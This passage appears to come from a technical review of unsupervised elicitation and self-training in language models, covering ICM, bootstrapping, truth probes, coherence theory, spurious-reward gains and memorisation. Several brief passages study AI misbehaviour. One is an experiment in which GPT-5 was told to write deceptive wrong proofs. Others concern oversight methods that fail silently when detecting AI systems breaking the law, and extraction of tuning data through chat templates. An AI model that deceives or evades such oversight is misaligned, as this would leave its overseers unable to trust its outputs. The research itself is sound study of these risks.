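For the Haiku assistant, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected to train a released model, and discarded the human preferences. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the pairs, trained a reward model on those, and used it to label the rest. They then trained a final reward model on all the pairs. This model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human preferences. The researchers then used each of these two reward models to train an assistant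 by reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the comparisons between the two.

Another Anthropic reward model judged those comparisons, so they don't show which assistant people would prefer. Both assistants were also far from a finished product. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained much longer on more data, won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

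The later version reports a less favourable result for ICM. With 5,000 pairs, ICM's labels produced a slightly better reward model than human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a worse one with Claude 4 Sonnet. The human labels helped most on two difficult parts of RewardBench, where Claude 4 Sonnet reached 66% with human labels and most of the other reward models scored close to chance. ICM was motivated by the idea that human labels should matter less as models get stronger, and this result runs against it. Wen and colleagues reply that ICM can't exceed what a model already knows, and they still expect it to outperform human labels once models are broadly better than people at the task.

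ICM did much better where human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### What the model has to know already

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, wrote pairs in which only one poem did, and asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model already judged poems by other criteria, and nothing in the data indicated that mentioning the sun mattered. The researchers describe such a concept as not salient to the model.

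The same would happen to any standard a developer holds but the model doesn't associate with the wording of the task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that ICM gives a developer limited control over the resulting model.

The other limit is that ICM needs many labelled claims in one prompt, and long documents don't leave room for them. For long inputs, the later version of the paper replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. This method splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, uses that model to relabel the part left out, and repeats this for every part. Within each group of related claims, the label the model is most confident in determines the others.

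### Simpler prompting does nearly as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested much simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM account for its results (*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*).

The simplest method puts a few claims with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, but the examples show the model the kind of task and that it should reply "True" or "False".

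Random labels help only up to a point. On GSM8K, they raised the model's accuracy to about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%. Bootstrapping closes most of that gap. The model labels some claims without examples, then labels a new batch with those predictions as examples in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues did this twice. Their best simple method also made the predictions consistent after each round by marking as True the answer the model was most confident about and as False any answer that contradicted it.

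The table shows how much of the gap between an untrained model and one given correct labels each method closed, across the datasets.

| Method | With examples in the prompt | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistent labels | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Neither method calculates mutual predictability, though bootstrapping may raise it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones. ICM's elaborate search therefore seems to add little on these tasks.

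The search also takes a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues report two to four iterations per label, but each iteration recalculates the probability of every label already in the set, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the work. With Llama 70B, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 claims with ICM, but about 40 minutes to label 1,000 by bootstrapping.

They couldn't reproduce ICM's results either, although the original researchers confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. A developer with no correct labels to compare against wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

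Two further findings weaken the original results. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule grouped answers by their correct labels, so all the false answers to a question had to get the same label. If the model recognised one of them as false, the rule could then label the rest false too. On the blog posts, the untrained model was right about 75% of the time, not 65% as first reported, and training on correct labels raised that only to about 78%. The model still did much better than people, but most of that advantage was there before training.

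### Correct labels pull ahead with more data

These comparisons all used about 2,000 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with up to about 30,000. Accuracy rose by about 10 points with correct labels, but with the simple unsupervised methods it mostly didn't rise, and in some runs it collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but accuracy still didn't improve with the extra data.

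The researchers' explanation is that a small set of labels mainly shows a model which of its existing abilities to use, while a large set also teaches it something new. Labels the model made itself can do only the first. ICM might do better than the simple methods at this scale, but the researchers didn't run it there. The original search would be hard to run on 30,000 examples anyway, because 64 times the data takes about 4,000 times the work.

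### How a truth probe works

Researchers can also examine a base model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without asking it to answer. They use a linear probe to look for one direction in these activations that separates true statements from false ones. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in 2022, finds such a direction without correct labels.

CCS shows the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Only one can be right, so a good probe should give the two versions confident scores that add up to 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 meet both conditions. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 contradict each other, while 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but don't show which answer is right. Before training, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtracts that average from each one, then does the same for the "No" versions, to keep the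 probe from just learning to detect the last word.

CCS can fail because many properties besides truth take opposite values for a claim and its negation. If a character in the prompt has an opinion about each claim, "agrees with the character" meets both conditions just as well, and earlier researchers had found cases where CCS learned this property instead.

### Three stress tests

The standard test datasets do not contain this kind of trap. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that do, along with datasets for two other problems that real data is likely to have. They tested prompting with random labels, bootstrapping, CCS and several other probes on Llama 3.1 models. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which train on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers and then judge harder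 claims. They did not fine-tune any model, and they used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it needs much less compute, so the results are indirect evidence about the full method.

#### A misleading cue

The first dataset pairs a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt adds that a professor gave the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This uninformative cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The likely reason is that an expert's opinion influences base models more than exclamation marks do.

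The results on political statements were more worrying. Each statement was labeled for accuracy and for left or right political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, the predictions of nearly every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only some ensembles, which combine many probes, avoided this. On comments from news sites, when the prompt was about sexually explicit content, most methods detected toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better. In both cases, the methods picked out a more prominent feature than the one specified in the prompt.

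#### Unbalanced data

A developer looking for malicious code will have plenty of harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured the chance that a method ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. That probe is trained on the number comparisons, so the imbalance doesn't affect its training data. All these scores may be a little too high, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, which gives a method another way to tell them apart.

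In mathematics, CCS got much worse when every training solution was right. This is expected, because all the "Yes" versions are then true, and subtracting their average should remove truth along with the word "Yes". The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but CCS then did as well as with balanced data, or better. The researchers have no explanation for this.

#### Questions without an answer

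The last dataset mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A useful method would give the solutions scores near the extremes and leave the opinions in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

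where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for the mathematics and the politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If the two sets of scores look the same, the result is 50%. If the averages are equal but the mathematics scores have four times the variance, it is 80%.

Every method trained without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that did well on the arithmetic. Their confidence was about as high on the political opinions as on the arithmetic. The researchers admit that mixing the two is artificial, and CCS partly learned to tell the two sources apart. But a developer who used these confidence scores to decide which labels to trust would have the same problem with any question the model can't answer.

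Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes and training a probe on unlabelled hard data and labelled easy data together. Both methods helped in some cases, but neither was reliable across the three tests.

### Failing without notice

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew that a method had failed because they had the correct labels, but the methods are meant for tasks where nobody has them. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the method has learned to detect something else, its labels will still be consistent and confident, and the mistake may stay hidden until it does serious damage.

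Good results on GSM8K or Alpaca are weak evidence against this problem, because those datasets are balanced, nearly every question has an answer, and truth is the most prominent difference between the claims. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on data that includes the expected difficulties. These tests are worth running, but a method could pass all three and still fail because of a difficulty nobody anticipated.

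### Coherence as a preference for simple answers

The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a reason why labels that fit together should tend to be right. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability of giving them all, one after another:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 p(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Each answer $a_n$ depends on the answers before it, but ICM predicts each label from all the others. Debate between two copies of a model fits this definition exactly, according to the paper, while bootstrapping and ICM are closely related to it.

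The paper illustrates coherence with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and something else on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and something else on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are then each more common than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But only 17.5% of people choose both mustard and ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers. Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately would miss that pair.

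A coherent set of answers is also a short one to describe. A pair with probability 0.3 takes 1.74 bits of information to specify, and a pair with probability 0.175 takes 2.51. In machine learning, a penalty for long descriptions is a standard way to stop a model from memorising its training examples, because a simple rule that fits them is more likely to hold elsewhere. Such penalties are known as regularisation. The paper proves that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of a set of answers on all questions differs from its accuracy on $N$ questions with known answers by at most

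$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

If the answers take 100 bits to describe and $\delta$ is 0.05, the difference is at most 32 points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000. ICM has no known answers, so $N$ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

The paper responds that the known answers are in the pretraining text, so a model trained on it already takes them into account. This would explain why maximising coherence alone can work. But the paper conjectures the required equivalence and argues for it only informally, and its proven results don't depend on it.

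### What the theory assumes about the pretrained model

Coherence depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The paper's main theorem is that the best choice is the model closest to the distribution that generates the right answers, and the paper assumes that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. "Best" means that it maximises a lower bound on accuracy in unlucky cases. The paper notes that another method could still do better in typical cases, and it doesn't compare coherence with other forms of regularisation.

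The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the model trained on the most text is closest to the right answers. Pretraining brings a model close to what people have written, which is a good guide to arithmetic but a poor one where a mistake is widespread. Suppose many webpages mistakenly recommend judging leftovers by smell. Then "rice that smells fine is safe", "chicken that smells fine is safe" and "you can smell dangerous bacteria" predict one another well, contradict nothing in the set, and follow from one short rule, so labelling all three True would score highly.

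The paper considers this objection under the heading of "coherent-but-false" answers. It argues that most false belief systems contradict something in the pretraining data, which lowers their coherence, and that better reasoning should expose more of the contradictions. That is plausible for conspiracy theories, which conflict with much other text. It is less convincing for a common false belief that few pages dispute, and the paper leaves open whether the data is enough to single out the right set of answers. The paper also suggests using an aligned model to supply the probabilities when the goal is good behaviour, but a misaligned model would make misaligned answers look coherent in the same way.

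The paper's small experiments give the theory some support. In one, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged GPT-5's solutions to hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 had been told to make some of the solutions wrong but convincing. The small model gave these deceptive solutions a higher probability than the honest ones. The honest solutions scored higher when the score instead measured how much the solutions in each group helped predict one another across related problems. It isn't known whether this method would catch mistakes that a model makes without being told to deceive.

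The other main experiment had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer 100 GSM8K questions repeatedly, using its answers to some as examples for the rest. This is a form of sharpening applied to a whole set of answers at once. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and accuracy on questions outside this set rose from about 30% to 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with different prompts, so the method probably recovered an ability the model already had. In some runs, the answers eventually became unnatural but still scored as coherent. If each run had stopped at its best round, the average would have been 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers.

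## When are the gains memorised rather than learned?

A model that scores higher after self-training may have learned to solve more problems, or only become better at retrieving answers it had already stored. "Memorisation" covers three separate faults, and a test for one can miss the other two.

### Three kinds of memorisation

Verbatim recall means reproducing pretraining text word for word. Researchers test for it by giving the model the opening of a document from its pretraining data and checking whether it continues with the same words. If a food-safety page begins "Chill cooked rice quickly and" and the model completes the paragraph exactly, it has stored the paragraph. The test requires access to the pretraining data, which many developers don't publish.

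When test questions contaminate a model's training data, the model can recall the answers instead of working them out. If a model can complete a test question given only the first half, the question was probably in its training data. To measure how much of the score depends on recall, researchers need problems written after the model was trained, or altered versions of the test problems, such as the same sum with different numbers.

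A model can memorise its own pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones, so rising agreement with them doesn't show that it has improved. Improvement is better measured by accuracy on held-out tasks, which were not used in training and whose answers come from another source. These tasks also show how far a mistake has spread. Suppose one pseudo-label wrongly says that leftover rice is safe to eat if it smells fine. If the model gives bad advice only about rice, it has memorised one bad label. If it also recommends the smell test for lentils and chicken, it has learned a bad rule, which is worse.

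In majority-vote training, many of the wrong rewards come from answers that appear moderately often. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between varied so much that their frequency was a weak predictor of whether they were correct.

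### Random rewards that raised test scores

Much of the recent work on recalled test answers follows from a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards came from the answer key. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers call rewards "spurious" when they are random, wrong or otherwise unrelated to correctness.

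A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Many self-alignment results in mathematics come from the same models and tests, so if random rewards can add 21 points, a similar gain from majority votes or confidence doesn't show that the model learned anything from them. The MATH-500 experiment with an AI judge, described earlier, did test random rewards as a control. They added less than a point, far less than the judge's rewards did.

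### The MATH-500 audit

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations for the result. The test problems might have leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, or Qwen might be good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training.

To check for a leak, they cut off each test problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and had the model continue it, always taking the most probable token. Given only the opening of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly wrote the rest of the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given the first 60%.

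| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % | Llama-3.1-8B, % |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model could hardly restore the exact wording of more than half of MATH-500 without having seen it. Majority-vote training produced its largest gains with this model on the first three tests in the table.

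The audit also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. On the shortened MATH-500 problems, the rate was 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama. This is weaker evidence that Qwen had stored the answers, because a model that had memorised only the questions could also restore a question and then work through it, as Qwen did in the example above.

Part of the gain from spurious rewards came from adapting to an unfamiliar prompt format. Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed format for conversations that they had not learned in pretraining. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without the template by choosing the most probable token at each step. They interpret this as recall of stored answers, but a model that had never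 seen the test would also gain from learning to handle an unfamiliar format.

### A test that could not have leaked

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems at random. Each problem in the resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes, and takes between 1 and 20 steps to solve. The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be positive. The researchers gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer $a$ and the right answer $b$, the reward is

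$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8586.00037, an answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward, 8587 earns about 0.5, and 4293 earns about 0.25.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. Besides the correct reward, they tried three spurious ones:

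- A random reward paid 1 or 0 with equal probability.
- An inverted reward paid only for wrong answers.
- A wrong-majority reward paid for matching the model's majority vote on problems where the vote was wrong.

With the correct reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. With random and wrong-majority rewards, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and those gains faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

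The wrong-majority reward, which trains a model on its own mistakes, noticeably raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500. A model that had simply fitted the wrong labels would have got worse, so something else must have outweighed their effect. The improvement mostly vanished on RandomCalculation.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination and not from mathematical ability. The first claim is better supported than the second. Besides being newer than MATH-500, RandomCalculation consists of long calculations on which the model is much less confident. They estimate that a typical token in a ten-step problem has a probability of about 0.5 before training. If random rewards help only where a model is already strong, they would fail on RandomCalculation even without contamination. A cleaner comparison would use altered MATH-500 problems of the same kind and difficulty.

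### Looking for stored answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. This would explain why Qwen needed training to produce the answers even if it had already memorised them. They looked for the switch in the model's layers.

The first evidence of memorisation came from perplexity, which falls as a model assigns a text higher probability. It was measured at several points while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. The model was assigning higher probability to the answers but getting worse at predicting the text around them. With Llama, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, which Qwen had not been trained on, both stayed high.

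The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the trained model's accuracy. The effect was strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. It came mainly from the feed-forward parts of the network, which other researchers have linked to stored facts. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to the signal.

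A further test restored the feed-forward parameters of some layers to their values before training. It used questions classed as leaked because the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 questions, % correct | MinervaMath questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78 | 50 |
| After training with spurious rewards | 98 | 88 |
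| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92 | 78 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. These layers clearly matter for the gains, but the results don't establish that they retrieve memorised answers. The untrained model got 78% of the MATH-500 questions it was supposed to get wrong right, so the selection was unreliable. MinervaMath is a bigger problem for the memorisation explanation, because accuracy fell most there even though Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in the earlier audit. Either the solutions leaked in some other wording, or these layers also do something besides recalling test problems.

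Yan and colleagues later built a more selective version, which weakens 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector flags a prompt that seems to trigger retrieval. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right, and none of the questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With this intervention, the model lost 19 of the 128 new right answers. If the other 109 also came from memory, the intervention failed to block most of the retrieval. A smaller Qwen2.5 model showed a similar pattern in the same layers, and the researchers limit their claim about the mechanism to that family.

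### Clipping, confidence and model strength

Shao and colleagues had suggested a cause in the training algorithm. GRPO uses clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, usually to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies. Wu and colleagues argue that under random rewards, this asymmetry slightly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. If those tokens belong to a memorised solution, clipping would make the model more likely to produce it.

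Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their experiment, accuracy on MATH-500 under random rewards often rose with clipping turned off and sometimes fell with it on. They also report that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This size comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because random updates tend to cancel out over many steps while a small bias can build up.

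Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater confidence can't be the general cause of these gains. This is also a reason for caution about confidence rewards, which are based on the assumption that a more confident model is a better one.

Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more. Suppose it writes $G$ answers to a problem and $n_c$ of them are right. With correct rewards, the right answers together receive an advantage over the group average of

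$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, 12 of them right, this comes to 3. Random rewards sometimes go to wrong answers and sometimes miss right ones, and Chen and colleagues call the resulting loss "damage". They show that the same formula gives the average damage, so it shrinks as a strong model gets stronger. For strong models, a smaller share of the damage comes from draws where the main error is rewarding wrong answers.

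This explains why random rewards should do less harm to a strong model, but not why they should help. The average damage equals the whole advantage, so random rewards don't reinforce the right answers on average, however strong the model is, and the improvement must come from something else.

The experiments fit the idea that a model's strength matters. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, although training broke down soon afterwards. It also improved with clipping, while a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not gain as much. When the training problems came from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without much progress, while two stronger models improved early on.

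Contamination may still help explain the gains, although Chen and colleagues take this as proof that it doesn't. The 1.5B model may be contaminated too, so its failure suggests only that contamination isn't enough by itself. The Llama model's success doesn't show that random rewards work without contamination, because Chen and colleagues state that its base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500.

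### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested on synthetic problems that no model could have memorised, using saved versions of OLMo 2, an open model, from different points in its training. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and another from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused data.

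Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. The later version gained more, whichever version had written the answers.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before, % | Average gain, points | Best run, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
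| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on that number.

The best runs make the gains look larger than they usually are. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Identifying the successful run also requires an answer key. The gains in the last row can't come mostly from a single run.

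In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. OLMo 2's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens, and the prompt contained no problem whose answer it could recall. It seems to have become more likely to use an approach that the instruction already suggested.

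Mao and colleagues describe what varies between the versions as "reachability", meaning the performance a model can reach with a given kind of training. The term doesn't explain the difference, but measuring reachability is useful because it can show differences that scores before training miss. Two versions of OLMo 2 both scored 3.5% before training, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

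The explanations compete less than their titles suggest, because the experiments behind them cover different models and tests.

| Explanation | Results it covers | Results it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Qwen's large gains on MATH-500 and small gains on newer tests | OLMo 2's gains on synthetic problems |
| Retrieval in layers 18–20 | Part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 | The large effect on MinervaMath |
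| Clipping | Why likely tokens might gain under random rewards | Gains with clipping turned off |
| Model strength | Gains in strong models, failure of a smaller Qwen model | Different gains from identical answers and rewards |
| Reachability | Different gains from identical answers and rewards | Why most runs in one condition gained almost nothing |

*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. For Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, contamination is certain enough that a gain on that test alone is poor evidence of learning. However, the OLMo 2 results show that a gain from random rewards doesn't prove that the model has memorised the test.

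### Self-training that weakened verbatim recall

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training base models on their own text weakened rather than strengthened what they had memorised. They gave the models only the marker that begins a document, let them write whatever came next, and fine-tuned them on about 5 million tokens of the result. They used no questions, scores or quality filters.

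The researchers measured verbatim recall in two Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages, a quarter of them computer code, and counted how many it continued word for word. The table shows the approximate counts before and after training at the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | Text passages recalled | Code passages recalled |
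|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 184 → about 5 | 1,900 → 950 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 540 → 34 | 2,660 → 1,390 |

The paper's summary reports that the number of recited passages fell by over 95%, but this holds only for ordinary text on the smaller model. Most of what the models could recite was code, and across all 40,000 passages the number fell by a little more than half. The models also gave lower probabilities to the true continuations, so they hadn't merely switched to a different first choice.

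The larger model improved slightly on multiple-choice tests at the same time, by about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.5 on HellaSwag. The smaller one improved at first and then got worse. Alemohammad and colleagues argue that the gains can't come from rehearsing memorised text, because rehearsal would have increased verbatim recall. The argument is convincing for these models and tests, but the main Pythia results don't include a comparison with fine-tuning on ordinary text, which might make a model forget exact wording just as much.

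The result also provides little evidence about contaminated mathematics tests, because the gains in mathematics came from a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which the researchers didn't measure verbatim recall. They did remove generated samples that shared eight-word sequences with the test questions, and they split the remaining samples by how similar in meaning they were to problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Training on the less similar samples raised the GSM8K score by almost as much as training on the more similar ones. This makes it unlikely that the model was training on test questions during self-training, but it could still have memorised them in pretraining and become better at using them.

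The source of the training text mattered more than its quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained most from training on its own text, less from Qwen2.5-7B's, and still less from that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with different training. Text from a Llama model often made Qwen2.5-0.5B worse. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on its own text, improved only on comprehension tests and got worse at code. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that self-training brings out abilities a model already has, which is close to what Mao and colleagues mean by reachability.

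### Does the format of the examples matter?

*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) suggests that models store less of a text's exact wording when they learn from questions and answers about it instead of the text itself. In the experiment, Qwen3-14B writes questions and answers about a passage, checks them against its existing knowledge, and trains mainly on those that pass. The finding is tentative because it comes from a small experiment in a single-author preprint.

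Choi measures memorisation by comparing the model's perplexity on a passage and on a paraphrase with the same facts:

$$\text{perturbation gap} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the paraphrase}}{\text{perplexity of the original}}$$

If training makes a passage's original wording much easier to predict but not a paraphrase, the gap between the two grows. Autolearn lowered the gap from 2.204 to 2.098, while fine-tuning on the raw passages lowered it to 2.194 at best. Three other models showed the same pattern. The question-and-answer format seems responsible for the larger drop, because removing Choi's adjustment to the training algorithm made almost no difference.

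But a smaller gap doesn't mean that the model learned more of the content. Multiplying the gap by the perplexity of the original passages gives a rough perplexity for the paraphrases. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this estimate fell from about 18.8 to 15.8 with Autolearn and to 14.8 with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore lowered perplexity more on the paraphrases too, and its gap was larger because it lowered perplexity even more on the original wording. At higher learning rates, Autolearn also raised the gap above its starting value.

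On 21 questions about new facts, average accuracy rose from 26.9% to 31.1% with Autolearn and to 29.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose sharply on some questions, such as one about graphene (from 6% to 54%), but fell significantly on three.

The check on the answers offered little protection against false information, so a format that reduces verbatim storage can still teach the model its own mistakes. The test material included 20 true passages about recent discoveries and 20 plausible fabrications. At least some questions from every tested fabrication passed the check, and every question passed for 68% of the fabrications, compared with 70% of the true passages.

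### Human labels in "self-generated" data

Models can also memorise the data developers used to tune them as assistants. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that this data is easy to extract. They use "alignment data" broadly, for any examples chosen to improve particular behaviour or skills, including mathematics.

Their method relies on the chat template, which developers usually introduce only during this later tuning. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn. With no request to answer, the model wrote both a user's question and a reply. They collected a million such samples and searched the published tuning data for the closest match to each.

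Comparing the texts letter by letter detected almost no memorisation, because small changes lower the score. In one sample, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed the incorrect answer options. The letter-by-letter score was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while a model that compares meaning scored the pair at 0.99. The researchers estimate that the letter-by-letter method misses at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data. However, they chose their threshold for similar meaning by judgement, and a model that had learned to write typical exercises would produce some close matches without recalling any particular exercise. The copied details in the arithmetic example are harder to explain that way.

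The recovered data was good enough to train another model. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 recovered samples, filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5, and compared it with a copy trained on the original data. The model trained on recovered data scored higher on GSM8K (78.5% compared with 73.8%) and about the same on general knowledge. It did worse on harder mathematics and much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% compared with 66.2%). A model trained with reinforcement learning also reproduced some of its training questions word for word, although the training had rewarded it for answers and not for repeating questions.

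Magpie, an existing method for making training data, prompts tuned models in much the same way and treats the results as synthetic. If people wrote or rated the original training examples, the "self-generated" ones reproduce some of their work, and a method that uses them depends on human annotation without counting it. The risk is greatest for methods that start from an instruction-tuned model, such as SAO. SAO's prompts ask for a question from a particular kind of person, which may draw out less memorised data than a bare template, but the OLMo 2 experiments didn't test this.

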